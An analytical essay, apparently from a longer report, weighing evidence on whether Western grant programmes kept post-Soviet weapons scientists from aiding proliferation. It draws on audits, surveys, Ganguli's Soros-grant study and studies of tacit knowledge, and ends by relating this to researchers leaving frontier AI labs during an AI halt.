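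Helms was right that some recipients still worked on weapons. The 1999 audit found some who did, and in 2001 most scientists paid by the Nuclear Cities Initiative still worked in Russia's weapons programme and drew a state salary. Congress later barred the Energy Department's older programme from paying anyone currently working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them, but the ban did not cover work on nuclear weapons.

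How much institutes relied on the programme's money to survive varied by place and year. In 2007 the programme supplied no more than 2% of the budget of the Kharkov Institute of Physics and Technology, one of Ukraine's largest research centres. It supplied more than half the budget of an electron-beam centre in Kyiv, but that centre had been spun off from a welding institute to work with foreign partners.

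The grants were larger, relative to Russian wages, in the 1990s. From 1994 to early 2001, the State and Defense Departments spent over $40 million, about $6 million a year, on projects involving the weapons institutes in Sarov, Snezhinsk or Zheleznogorsk. Paying each of the roughly 20,000 staff at Sarov's laboratory $50 a month would have cost $12 million a year. Some of the grant money went to other institutes and to equipment, but it was still enough to affect whether scientists stayed. Grants to staff also reduce an institute's need to raise wages.

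But the grants were meant to keep scientists where they were. A bomb designer who stays in Sarov and works on Russian warheads has not helped a new state get nuclear weapons, and Russia would have kept its nuclear arsenal anyway. The objection is more serious for biology, because any surviving weapons programme would have violated the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. It is also more serious for young recruits, who had no dangerous skills until an institute taught them.

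Members of Congress raised another form of the objection in February 2008, when they pointed out that some of the institutes had supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. The Energy Secretary, Samuel Bodman, replied that the grants did not help Iran's nuclear programme, because scientists were paid only for work they delivered. Arnaudo reports that Bodman admitted he did not know whether any of the money went to the institutes' overheads.

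### Contact and access

The programmes' defenders could point to benefits other than jobs. Each American-funded project at the science centres had a Western collaborator, who often visited the institute or invited its scientists abroad. Project scientists were in touch with the centres' staff about once a week. The Energy Department said it would keep relying partly on the judgement of American experts who had been inside the institutes. It had few other sources of information, since the Russian government refused to hand over scientists' résumés.

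The projects gave Americans some access to places that few foreigners could enter, and part of the money that stayed in America, on travel and laboratory staff, paid for that access. An American laboratory official saw fibre-optic equipment at a weapons institute in Snezhinsk on a visit for the older programme. Two years later, the Russians would not let him in to see the same equipment for the Nuclear Cities Initiative.

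But Russia chose which institutes to open, and it kept the military biological ones closed. In 1999 GAO also warned that some projects might have unintentionally given Russian scientists knowledge with military uses. The auditors put no value on access, so their figures leave out a real benefit as well as some of the risk.

### What the audits could not measure

An audit can establish how many people a programme paid and for how many days, but not how many of them would otherwise have sold their skills. Suppose two missile engineers at the same institute each worked 50 days on a grant. Their timesheets would look the same even if one would never have left Russia and the other had turned down an Iranian offer because of the grant money.

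A programme may have succeeded even if it was poorly targeted. If 54% of the participants had no weapons skills, much of the money did nothing to prevent proliferation, but the few people at real risk may have been among the other 46%. Even perfect targeting would not prove success, because most weapons scientists may never have considered selling their skills.

The institutes' own accounts are only slightly better evidence. Many officials told the auditors in 2007 that the grant money had been particularly useful in the hard years of the late 1990s. Officials at the Kharkov institute knew of no specialist who had gone to a country of concern, though many of their younger specialists had left for places like Germany, Israel and the United States. But institutes that want more grants have a reason to praise past ones, and a director may not hear about a colleague who answers questions from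 such a country by e-mail. A better test would compare scientists who received grants with similar scientists who did not.

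## Did the grants change what scientists did? A survey and a natural experiment

In late 2002 Deborah Yarsike Ball, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to compare those who had received grants with those who had not, which the audits had not done. They asked, among other things, whether the scientists would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. A few years later the economist Ina Ganguli used a quirk in the rules of an emergency grant programme to compare what similar scientists did, with and without the money, in the decade after the grants.

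### Who answered the survey

The State Department paid for the survey to find out whether the ISTC worked. In *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, Gerber and Ball (2008) report that they picked twenty institutes near large cities, all of which had received some ISTC money. The ISTC wrote to the directors asking for access and supplied lists of everyone who had applied to it. The researchers drew names at random from these lists, and interviewers from a Russian polling firm added colleagues who had never applied. Each respondent got $10. Only 52 of the scientists they contacted refused.

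All twenty institutes were "open", meaning that they had never formally belonged to the weapons complex, though some of their staff did military research. According to the Wilson Center, the atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey did not include the bomb designers of Sarov and Snezhinsk. In 2004 the researchers obtained 600 interviews at eleven closed biological institutes, but only by agreeing to let the institutes' own employees ask the questions. Respondents had an obvious reason to tell a colleague that they would not work for Iran. Gerber and Ball left these interviews out of their 2008 article, though they note that the answers on other subjects were very similar.

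The survey also missed scientists who had already left. Interviewers had to replace 130 of the scientists they first sampled because those scientists were working abroad or far away, and another 83 because they had left their institutes. Those replaced probably included some of the scientists most willing to move.

### One in five would consider going

Ball reported in a 2004 lecture on the results that 21% of the scientists were willing to consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. That figure covers any work in their own field, which might not involve weapons. It was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had never applied or had been turned down. If the grants caused the whole gap, they cut willingness by about half.

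These percentages are not quite consistent. Ball also told the audience that half of the respondents had received Western grants, which would make the average 18.5%. The sampling probably explains the discrepancy. The researchers deliberately interviewed more grant recipients than a random draw would have produced, then weighted the answers to match the real mix of scientists. Foreign grant recipients made up 68% of the raw sample and 41% after weighting. With a 41% share, 12% and 25% average to just under 20%, which agrees with the "one-fifth" in the abstract of Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). The 50% in the lecture matches neither share and may rest on a different definition of a Western grant. One in five is the safest figure to use.

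Chance alone probably does not explain the 13-point gap between 12% and 25%. In a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be about six or seven points. The true margin is wider because scientists at the same institute tend to give similar answers, but the gap is still large.

Scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than their colleagues. The ISTC could not have identified the tempted ones by their weapons work, so it had good reason to select people by skill. Older scientists, women, and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing. The effect of age is mildly reassuring. Anyone who had held a senior post in a Soviet weapons programme was well into middle age by 2002, so the people with the most knowledge to sell were in the less willing group.

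Most of the scientists surveyed accepted some limits on military work abroad. In Gerber and Ball's weighted figures, 62% thought that Russian scientists who do such work hurt Russia, and the same share wanted the government to control who may do it. But a third thought a scientist should be free to join a military project in any country he likes. Half agreed that it was unrealistic to expect scientists to care how clients use their results when money rules everything. Younger scientists felt less duty to Russia and less responsibility for how others use their work.

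Some ISTC grant recipients held this view too. When Gerber and Ball ran focus groups with ISTC-funded physicists in 2001, one group compared a scientist to a prostitute, who will do whatever work clients pay for. If these physicists turned down work for Iran, it may have been because they had a better offer.

### Whether the grants caused the gap

To get a Western grant, a scientist had to want one, help write a proposal, get it approved by an institute and a government, and beat other applicants. Scientists who managed this probably had more foreign colleagues and better prospects in Germany or the United States, so an offer from Tehran would have tempted them less even without a grant. This would make the grants look more effective than they were.

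Patriotism could bias the comparison in the other direction. Scientists who had never applied for a foreign grant felt a stronger duty to serve Russia than those who had, by about half a standard deviation after adjusting for age, ethnicity and several other differences. Gerber and Ball suggest that some patriots see foreign money as a mild form of treason. If patriots are also less likely to work for Iran, many scientists without grants would have refused anyway, and the true effect of the grants is larger than the gap between scientists with and without them. We can't tell from the survey which bias is bigger.

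Russian grants provide a partial check. Winning one also takes ability and effort, yet scientists with Russian grants were no less willing to work in the four countries than scientists without them. So the gap does not simply reflect capable people winning grants and staying at home. But Russian grants were smaller and did not require foreign contacts to win, and more than three quarters of the scientists had received one, which left few without one for comparison.

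Statistical controls can remove differences that the questionnaire measured. Age, sex and living near Moscow all predicted willingness, so a fair comparison must hold them constant. Gerber and Ball's 2008 analysis of other answers from the same survey controlled for these traits and for ethnicity, field, degree, post, salary, contracts, publications and conferences abroad. Even these controls leave out whether a scientist has a friend at a German university or a sick parent in Novosibirsk, and either could affect both the chance of a grant and the wish to leave.

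Interviewers also told respondents that the survey would evaluate Western programmes supporting Russian science. A scientist living on a grant had a reason to give the answer the donor wanted, and a scientist without one may have thought that admitting to temptation would bring in more money. Both biases would widen the gap between the two groups. Gerber and Ball write that State Department officials never pressed them to shape the results, and the pair's openness about their sampling makes this easy to believe. Still, Ball worked for one of the American laboratories that took part in such programmes, and she closed her lecture by calling for the programmes to be adequately funded.

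The larger weakness is that the survey measured intentions. If one in five senior weapons scientists had gone abroad, that would be at least 6,000 people, but public sources count 16. Many cases may be unknown, but saying yes to an interviewer also doesn't commit anyone to going. At the rate of the known cases, a sample of 602 scientists would probably not include even one who would really go, so the survey cannot show whether grants changed the minds of the few who would. A survey asking AI researchers what they would do under a halt would also measure only intentions.

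### Five hundred dollars for three papers

Ganguli could study what scientists did because George Soros's foundation used a simple publication cutoff to award its grants. In December 1992 Soros, a financier, announced that he would spend $100 million over two years to support former Soviet scientists. His International Science Foundation wanted to get cash to them quickly, so it automatically gave $500 to eligible applicants who had published at least three articles in recognised journals since 1988. Applicants also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year.

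The foundation paid out the money within four months of announcing the programme. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) reports that more than 26,000 people each received $500, about a year's salary for a scientist at the time. The total was about $13 million, roughly the cost of 42 average ISTC projects. Nobody checked afterwards how the recipients spent their time. Many told Ganguli that they had used the money simply to live on.

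Ganguli used a method called regression discontinuity, which here meant comparing only scientists just on either side of the cutoff for a grant. Scientists that close to the cutoff should be nearly alike, so if their later careers differ, the grant is the likely cause. Comparing everyone who got the money with everyone who did not would be misleading, because productive scientists were more likely to qualify and would have published more anyway.

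Even here, a scientist with three papers in five years is noticeably more productive than one with two. Ganguli therefore used the date of the oldest paper. Suppose two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992, and one also published a paper in 1988 while the other published one in 1987. The first has three papers that count and can get $500. The second has only two, because the 1987 paper is a year too old. Scientists publishing in 1987 could not have known that the date would affect their eligibility for an American financier's grant six years later.

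Ganguli did this for about 2,600 scientists whose oldest of the three papers appeared between 1983 and 1991. She plotted what they did after 1993 against the year of that paper. Productivity normally changes gradually with that year, so a sudden jump between 1987 and 1988 would show the effect of qualifying for the grant.

In practice, many scientists who qualified did not get the grant, mostly because they had not applied. Only 26% of those with a 1988 paper received it. Her records also show grants to 11% of those with a 1987 paper, which she puts down to errors in matching names and publications. Crossing the line therefore raised the chance of a grant by about 15 percentage points. To find the effect of the grant itself, she divided:

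*effect of the grant = jump in the outcome at the line ÷ jump in the share of people with a grant*

The average number of papers published from 1994 to 1997 jumped by about 0.4 at the line. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives between two and three extra papers for each scientist who got a grant because they were on the right side of it. Her full estimate, which accounts for career length, is 1.9.

The method fails if the two groups already differed. They looked much alike. Scientists in both had published about four papers each from 1978 to 1986, although 71% of the qualifying group lived in Russia, against 64% of the other. Ganguli also repeated the comparison for scientists who had just reached or just missed a fourth paper. All of these scientists qualified for the grant, so she expected no jump between them and found none.

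### More papers and longer careers

The table gives Ganguli's estimates from 2011. The second column shows the baseline, which is how the scientists just below the line did. "Unclear" marks an estimate that she could not distinguish from zero, even at the loose 10 percent significance level.

| Outcome | Just below the line | Effect of grant, everyone | Outside Moscow | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
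| Papers, 1994 to 1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Papers, 1998 to 2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | +3.6 | unclear |
| Still publishing, 1994 to 1997 | 60% | unclear | +38 points | unclear |
| Still publishing, 1998 to 2002 | 50% | +41 points | +62 points | unclear |
| Emigrated after 1993 | 10% | unclear | unclear | −32 points |

The grant more than doubled a scientist's output, at a cost to Soros of about $100 per extra paper. It also kept people in science, which Ganguli measured by whether they published anything in the period. This effect appeared only outside Moscow, where $500 went further and there were fewer other grants or attractive jobs outside science.

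Surprisingly, a $500 grant still mattered nine years later. Ganguli suggests that it carried people through the worst period until conditions improved, and that the prestige of the award may have helped them win more money. More was available from abroad. Vladimir Fortov, a former head of Russia's main science foundation, estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of Russian basic science in 1995. But only scientists still working in a laboratory could apply for this funding.

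The exact sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction. Ganguli divides the measured jump by a small number, which multiplies any error in it by seven or eight. Outside Moscow, an increase of 62 percentage points from the overall baseline of about 50% would mean that more than 100% of scientists were still publishing. The baseline there may have been lower, but the estimate is still probably too high. Her significance tests also rest on only nine groups, one for each year of the oldest paper, which can make results look more certain than they are.

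Ganguli also tracked only the scientists who had published a paper in 1987 or 1988. After 1993, those who qualified for a grant published about 20% more per year than those who did not, and 37% more outside Moscow. These figures average over everyone who qualified, most of whom never received a grant, so the effect on a recipient would be larger. They support the main finding without relying on the division.

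The final version of *Saving Soviet Science*, published in an economics journal (Ganguli 2017), again reported that the grants more than doubled publications and kept scientists in science, and that the effects lasted. These two results are the strongest evidence that modest payments changed what post-Soviet scientists did.

### Emigration went both ways

A $500 grant could keep a scientist at home by helping him feed his family, or help him leave by paying for a visa and a plane ticket. In the 2011 version, Ganguli found no clear effect on emigration overall. But in Moscow, which had most of the embassies and the main international airport, recipients who stayed in science were 32 percentage points less likely to emigrate.

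This figure is hard to accept at face value, since only 10% of the comparison group emigrated. Moscow's rate may have been higher than the average, but probably not three times as high. The simple counts show little effect. Among scientists nearest the cutoff who were still publishing, about 21 of the 211 who did not qualify emigrated (10%), as did about 28 of the 301 who qualified (9%). The grant may well have kept some Moscow scientists from emigrating, but the evidence for this is weak.

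Soros also gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists, chosen by the standing of the journals they had published in. The leaders of these teams were nearly 6 percentage points more likely to emigrate than similar scientists whose teams got nothing. Ganguli thinks the money kept them productive in the short run, so they could take a job abroad later. The foundation had destroyed its original scores, so she could not use the same method for these grants and instead matched each winner with a non-winner who had a similar record. The winners' scores were still slightly higher, so foreign universities might have wanted them more even without the grants.

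The abstract of the 2017 article does not mention emigration, so Ganguli's early results on emigration are best treated as suggestive, unlike her results on publications and careers.

If the team result is right, it is relevant to the ISTC, which also paid scientists to keep up their research and meet Western colleagues. Such a programme probably helps some of its best scientists emigrate. That does little harm to non-proliferation if they go somewhere like Boston, but it works against the aim of keeping talent in Russia.

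### What publication records miss

The Soros grants went to scientists who published openly, many of them at the Academy of Sciences, so a warhead designer whose reports were all secret could not have qualified. The recipients who emigrated went mostly to the United States, Israel or Europe, so even a reliable estimate of how the grants affected their emigration would be weak evidence about moves to Iran or North Korea.

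Ganguli recorded scientists as emigrants if they published a paper with a foreign address. A scientist who went to Tehran to do secret work would have stopped publishing, so she would have counted him as having left science, the same as a scientist who had opened a shop. Such cases were surely too rare to affect her averages, but her method could not have detected them.

Keeping people in science was also a different goal from keeping their skills away from other states. Soros wanted to save Soviet science, so he counted a physicist who stayed in the laboratory as a success. For non-proliferation the result is mixed, because a grant that keeps a physicist in the laboratory also keeps his skills in practice. But the dangerous combination is current skills and no income, and the Soros grants supplied the income for a year at very little cost.

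The timing may have mattered as much as the amount. Soros paid in 1993, when some scientists were earning $7 a month or less, and a year before the ISTC funded its first project. The foundation could act at once because it used a crude rule, three papers in five years, but that rule could not identify people with dangerous skills. To reach those people as quickly, an agency would have needed a reliable list of weapons scientists before the Soviet collapse, and no Western government had one.

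### Where the mathematicians went

Mathematicians are easier to trace than weapons scientists because almost all their work appears in journals. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) used records of every mathematics paper of the previous seventy years, including authors' affiliations. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians moved to other countries after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a large fraction of them settled in the United States.

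This fits what most emigrant Soviet scientists did. They went where there were universities, colleagues and decent salaries, and the countries that worried Western governments offered few of these. Grants had little to do with that choice. But no special weapons programme was recruiting mathematicians, so their destinations are only a rough guide to where a missile engineer would have gone. Like Ganguli's data, these records also do not show what happened to anyone who took up secret work.

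Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from the West for seventy years, and in some fields it was well ahead. Yet American mathematicians in those fields published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived. Some moved to weaker universities, and others stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, so there is no evidence that total output grew much. Borjas and Doran put this down to competition for a limited number of posts and limited attention from readers.

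A country that already has plenty of experts may therefore gain less from hiring more of them than their number suggests, while a country with almost none, such as China when Qian Xuesen returned, is likely to gain more. A single missile engineer might help a small programme more than a hundred mathematicians helped America. The countries that it was most important to keep Soviet experts from joining were also those where each expert could contribute the most.

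The newcomers passed on a good deal through teaching. Students whose advisers were Soviet émigrés published more over their careers than other students at the same universities. Borjas and Doran also cite work by the economist Fabian Waldinger showing that when scientists left Nazi Germany, their doctoral students suffered but their co-authors did not become less productive. Losing a brilliant scientist apparently does more harm to students, who need someone to learn from, than to established colleagues. This is a reason to take the training of foreign students at least as seriously as the emigration of experts, although weapons scientists have received most of the attention.

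### Ukrainian scientists since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted the careers of another large group of scientists trained in the Soviet tradition, some of whom the Kyiv centre had paid. By 2023 about 5% of Ukraine's research staff had gone abroad, along with about 8% of university staff who both teach and do research. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2024) draws on research about scientists driven out of Nazi Germany.

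These departure rates are low for a country under bombardment, but they are weak evidence of whether scientists wanted to stay. Ukraine has barred most men of military age from leaving since the invasion began, and many of its scientists are men of that age. Wartime patriotism is also a stronger reason to stay than a grant, and Russian scientists felt less of it in 1993. The Ukrainian figures don't separate the effects of the travel ban, patriotism and grants, and they count botanists together with missile engineers. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of Soros's three-paper rule in the aid to Ukraine that could be used to measure the aid's effect.

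## How much a departing weapons expert can carry

A weapons scientist who takes a job in Tehran or Pyongyang does harm only if the people there can learn what he knows. The best evidence on this comes from interviews with people who built weapons and from histories of states that tried to copy their weapons. Some of the researchers who gathered it think an expert's skill is very hard to transfer, while others think a determined state can manage without the expert.

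### What the bomb designers said

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American, and argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. The full study is in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

Designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but they did not fully trust them. One designer said the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers therefore had to judge which results to believe, which they learned by working beside senior colleagues and seeing their own predictions fail in nuclear tests. A recruit with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. In the late 1980s the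 United States had perhaps fifty to seventy good designers.

No weapons designer worked alone. Senior colleagues reviewed each proposal, and by one account only about one in twenty got as far as a test. The paperwork never specified everything, so production workers developed their own skill at filling the gaps. When a part came out slightly scratched, for example, the factory asked the laboratory whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system. A designer who emigrated would no longer have the help of those reviewers and production workers.

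Many of these people wanted nuclear testing to continue, so they had a reason to stress their own judgement as a skill that can only be learned through testing. But the minority who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of judgement either. A more serious limit on their evidence is that nearly all of them had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. A state that wants a first, bulky bomb needs less finesse.

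### Two attempts to copy the American bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviets had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, but nobody who had worked on the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design, asked for 70 people. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, and the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Fuchs's papers did help, by giving the Soviets the confidence to try fewer approaches at once.

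Britain is the closest historical equivalent to a state that hires a whole group of foreign experts. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped to write a manual from memory so that Britain could avoid repeating the laboratory's work. They could list the bomb's components, but they had been scattered across a technical staff of about 3,000 and had never made most of those components. Planners in 1944 had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The work took five years, and the team changed the design along the way.

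These durations overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, a far larger job than designing the bomb, and Britain was short of skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that every country after the United States seems to have succeeded with its first test, which counts against their view. Missing know-how added years of work for large staffs, but it did not prevent these states from building a bomb.

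They therefore claim only a limited kind of uninvention. After a break of perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of the work even if it had the old documents, and other governments might notice in time. It would still have an easier job than Los Alamos did, because everyone now knows that the bomb works, civilian industry teaches some of the same skills, and a crude weapon might need less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a crude bomb would be fairly easy for anyone who had the nuclear material. He later co-authored a less alarming analysis, which held that the makers would need hands-on experience in several quite different trades.

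### Why biological recipes travel badly

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail, because much depends on how managers organise the work and whether scientists can learn from one another. Living organisms also behave unpredictably, according to the publisher's summary of her later book, because they respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them. A procedure that worked in one laboratory may therefore fail in another, and the scientists who developed it may not know which of their habits made it work.

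After a 1979 accident at its military plant in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new plant had the old one's written procedures and some of its experienced staff, but it still needed several years to get the process working. An émigré in Tehran would have had none of the advantages that made this about as easy as a transfer can be: people and papers moving together, inside one country, with plenty of money.

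In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that money, recipes and equipment are not enough, because some of the necessary skill exists only in the experience of the people who did the work. In a 2013 talk, summarised by Patel (2013), she complained that American analysts of biological threats concentrate on written knowledge and overlook tacit knowledge.

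Secrecy makes learning harder still. A forbidden programme must keep its staff away from outside colleagues who might spot mistakes, and often from one another. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with ample money and some university-trained scientists, tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to spread biological agents but caused no known casualties with them.

These cases are limited evidence that weapons skills are hard to transfer. A badly managed programme might fail even if the skills were easy to transfer, and retired weapons scientists may like to think that their work was difficult. Vogel's conclusion also concerns weapons that could kill on a large scale, and a group seeking a less deadly weapon could manage with less skill.

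### Centrifuges built largely at home

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who once advised the State Department, studied the gas centrifuge, which most recent nuclear aspirants have chosen for enriching uranium. His *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had examined 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He said the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up.

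Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes a finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Australia, for example, began in the 1960s with two engineers and had no more than six researchers on the project in its first three years. Zippe's unclassified report helped by putting a working design in the public domain.

Kemp's sample probably makes newcomers look more capable than they are. Governments tend to start a centrifuge programme only if they think they can finish it, and several of his countries, such as Sweden and Italy, already had advanced industries. He also accepts that running a research programme is still hard, and that this seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how Iraq's centrifuge work floundered until several German engineers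 came to help.

Union Carbide, an American government contractor, had come to a similar view decades earlier. It judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. On that view, a foreign expert mainly affects how soon a country can build the plant.

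### Where the two views really conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the technologies. An engineer can spin a centrifuge in a workshop, watch it break, change something and try again the next day. Bomb designers got few full tests, and a biologist's material may change between attempts. Learning without a teacher is easiest when mistakes are obvious and easy to recover from, so Kemp can be right about centrifuges and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley right about anthrax. Kemp's argument also makes skill in bomb design matter more, because if many states can enrich uranium for themselves, that skill is a larger part of what they still need to build a bomb.

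Researchers disagree about how to read the nuclear record as a whole. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise that each new programme took longer than the first one, even though it had more information to work from. Kemp emphasises that states usually succeeded. He concludes that governments should spend less effort on controlling technology and more on the fears and ambitions that make states want the bomb. For a government deciding whether to pay idle experts, the two readings differ less than they seem to, because both imply that losing an expert delays a programme. Kemp thinks the delay is short, at least for centrifuges. He is probably right about those, but his evidence doesn't extend to biology.

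These sources all agree that management matters. Kemp's exceptions, Libya and perhaps Iraq, failed at it, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also found it lacking in biological weapons programmes.

### One expert or a team

In the British case, more than twenty people together did not know everything a bomb programme requires, which suggests that no single person could. The North Korean recruiter of 1992 seems to have understood this, because he tried to bring out dozens of missile engineers together.

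A single person can still tell others which approach works, as Fuchs did for Khariton's team, and so spare them from trying approaches that fail. This knowledge is most valuable to a buyer who already has competent engineers stuck on a particular problem. A buyer without such a team would need a group of experts and would have to manage them well. Physics Today raises the question of where the newer nuclear states found their workforce if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet scientists. Kemp's histories suggest that they mostly trained their own centrifuge workers.

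If skill is spread across a team, Parachini and colleagues were right to count technicians as part of the threat. The machinist who knows how to hold a part, or the technician who can tell when a culture is going wrong, may know things the senior scientist never did.

### How fast the skill fades

Nobody has measured how quickly a weapons expert forgets. The nearest thing to an experiment is the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the laboratories came to rely more on their computer programs, and that younger staff really believed the results once some of the senior people had left. When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons. They had become overconfident without tests to check their results, but this does not show that any individual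 had forgotten much in three years.

In 1993, 22 leading current and retired Los Alamos staff met to discuss the laboratory's future, and several worried that without tests people would certify weapons on little or no data. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, as saying that design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. All of this concerns institutions losing knowledge over decades, as people retire without successors.

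People probably keep most of a hard-won skill for years, as Zippe did, so a cooling-off period of two or three years probably won't make anyone much less capable.

An expert can also lose value without forgetting anything. Dennis points out that what counts as tacit knowledge changes over time, and a buyer who can purchase a computer program no longer needs the person who did the calculation by hand. But Iraq bought excellent equipment and relevant software before 1991, and inspectors still judged its lack of skilled people to be its main weakness.

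### Whether civilian work keeps the skill alive

MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence supports the objection that suitable civilian work keeps weapons skills in practice, though they do not discuss the redirection programmes. They call the nuclear power industry the most important source of bomb-relevant skill outside weapons programmes, and note that foreign cooperation on nuclear power made South Africa's engineers more competent. They also list diamond production as a civilian use of the explosives skills that weapons designers need, and Danilenko took that trade to Iran.

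According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that even a thorough knowledge of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into weapons expertise. But she is describing people who start from civilian science. A former weapons scientist already has the specialised skills that civilian work cannot teach. A grant for vaccine research keeps the laboratory skills common to both kinds of work in practice, while the specialised skills go unused and presumably fade, though slowly.

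That slowness weakens the objection for the early 1990s. An unemployed designer would have been poor and still useful to a foreign buyer for years. Many grant recipients were still working on Russian weapons, so their skills would have stayed sharp without the grants. The case for paying scientists was good while they were desperate but weakened as Russia recovered, because the money then bought less loyalty while still keeping them in practice.

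Two features of the programmes look worse in this light. First, projects usually kept colleagues together at their old institutes, which made them easier to watch but also preserved the team, the hardest thing for a foreign buyer to assemble. Dispersing them into ordinary jobs would have broken up that collective skill, but the programmes would have lost track of the individuals. Second, the money helped institutes recruit young staff, who could learn the older scientists' tacit knowledge and keep it from dying out.

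## How much of frontier AI depends on its researchers

A researcher who leaves a leading AI laboratory loses access to its data centres, much as a bomb designer who emigrated lost access to the factory and test site that his work depended on. Much of what the researcher knows is useful only to someone who also has a data centre. The harm a departure could do during an AI halt therefore depends on how much of AI progress comes from ideas and how much from computing power.

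### What a researcher takes along

Some algorithmic secrets can be explained in a short conversation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes them as "often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure". The Chinchilla scaling laws, now public, are an example. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more computing power to use most of it for a larger model and only a little for more training data. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Anyone can pass on that finding in a sentence, but the experiments behind it would have taken eight powerful AI chips about a year to run.

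Knowledge of what failed is nearly as easy to pass on, and outsiders can rarely read about it because published papers mostly report successes. Scher cites practitioners who say many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. A researcher who has seen the large experiments can tell a new employer which ideas to skip, much as Fuchs's papers let the Soviets try fewer approaches at once.

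Experience of running very large training jobs is harder to pass on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting. An engineer who has dealt with many such failures knows where to look, but this skill is useless until the new employer has a large cluster of chips, and it is usually spread across a team.

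### What eight chips can do

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computing it takes to develop a new training method. Barnett chose two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Llama 3 from the American company Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Together, the models used 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the number of arithmetic operations in the original paper's experiments and the total speed of the chips used. These two measures can differ widely. For example, testing a new way to divide a calculation among hundreds of chips may take few operations but still requires hundreds of chips.

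About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. About half would have been possible with no more computing operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Scher points out that eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but that no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

The examples below come from Barnett's appendix. The last column assumes that the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

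| Innovation | Operations | Hardware, in H100s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 1 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of it (2022) | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1 × 10²³ | not given | about a year |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory (2024) | 1.6 × 10²³ | not given | about 18 months |
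| Tensor parallelism, which splits a model across chips (2019) | 7 × 10²² | 64 | too few chips |
| PTD-P, which combines several ways of splitting (2021) | negligible | 480 | too few chips |

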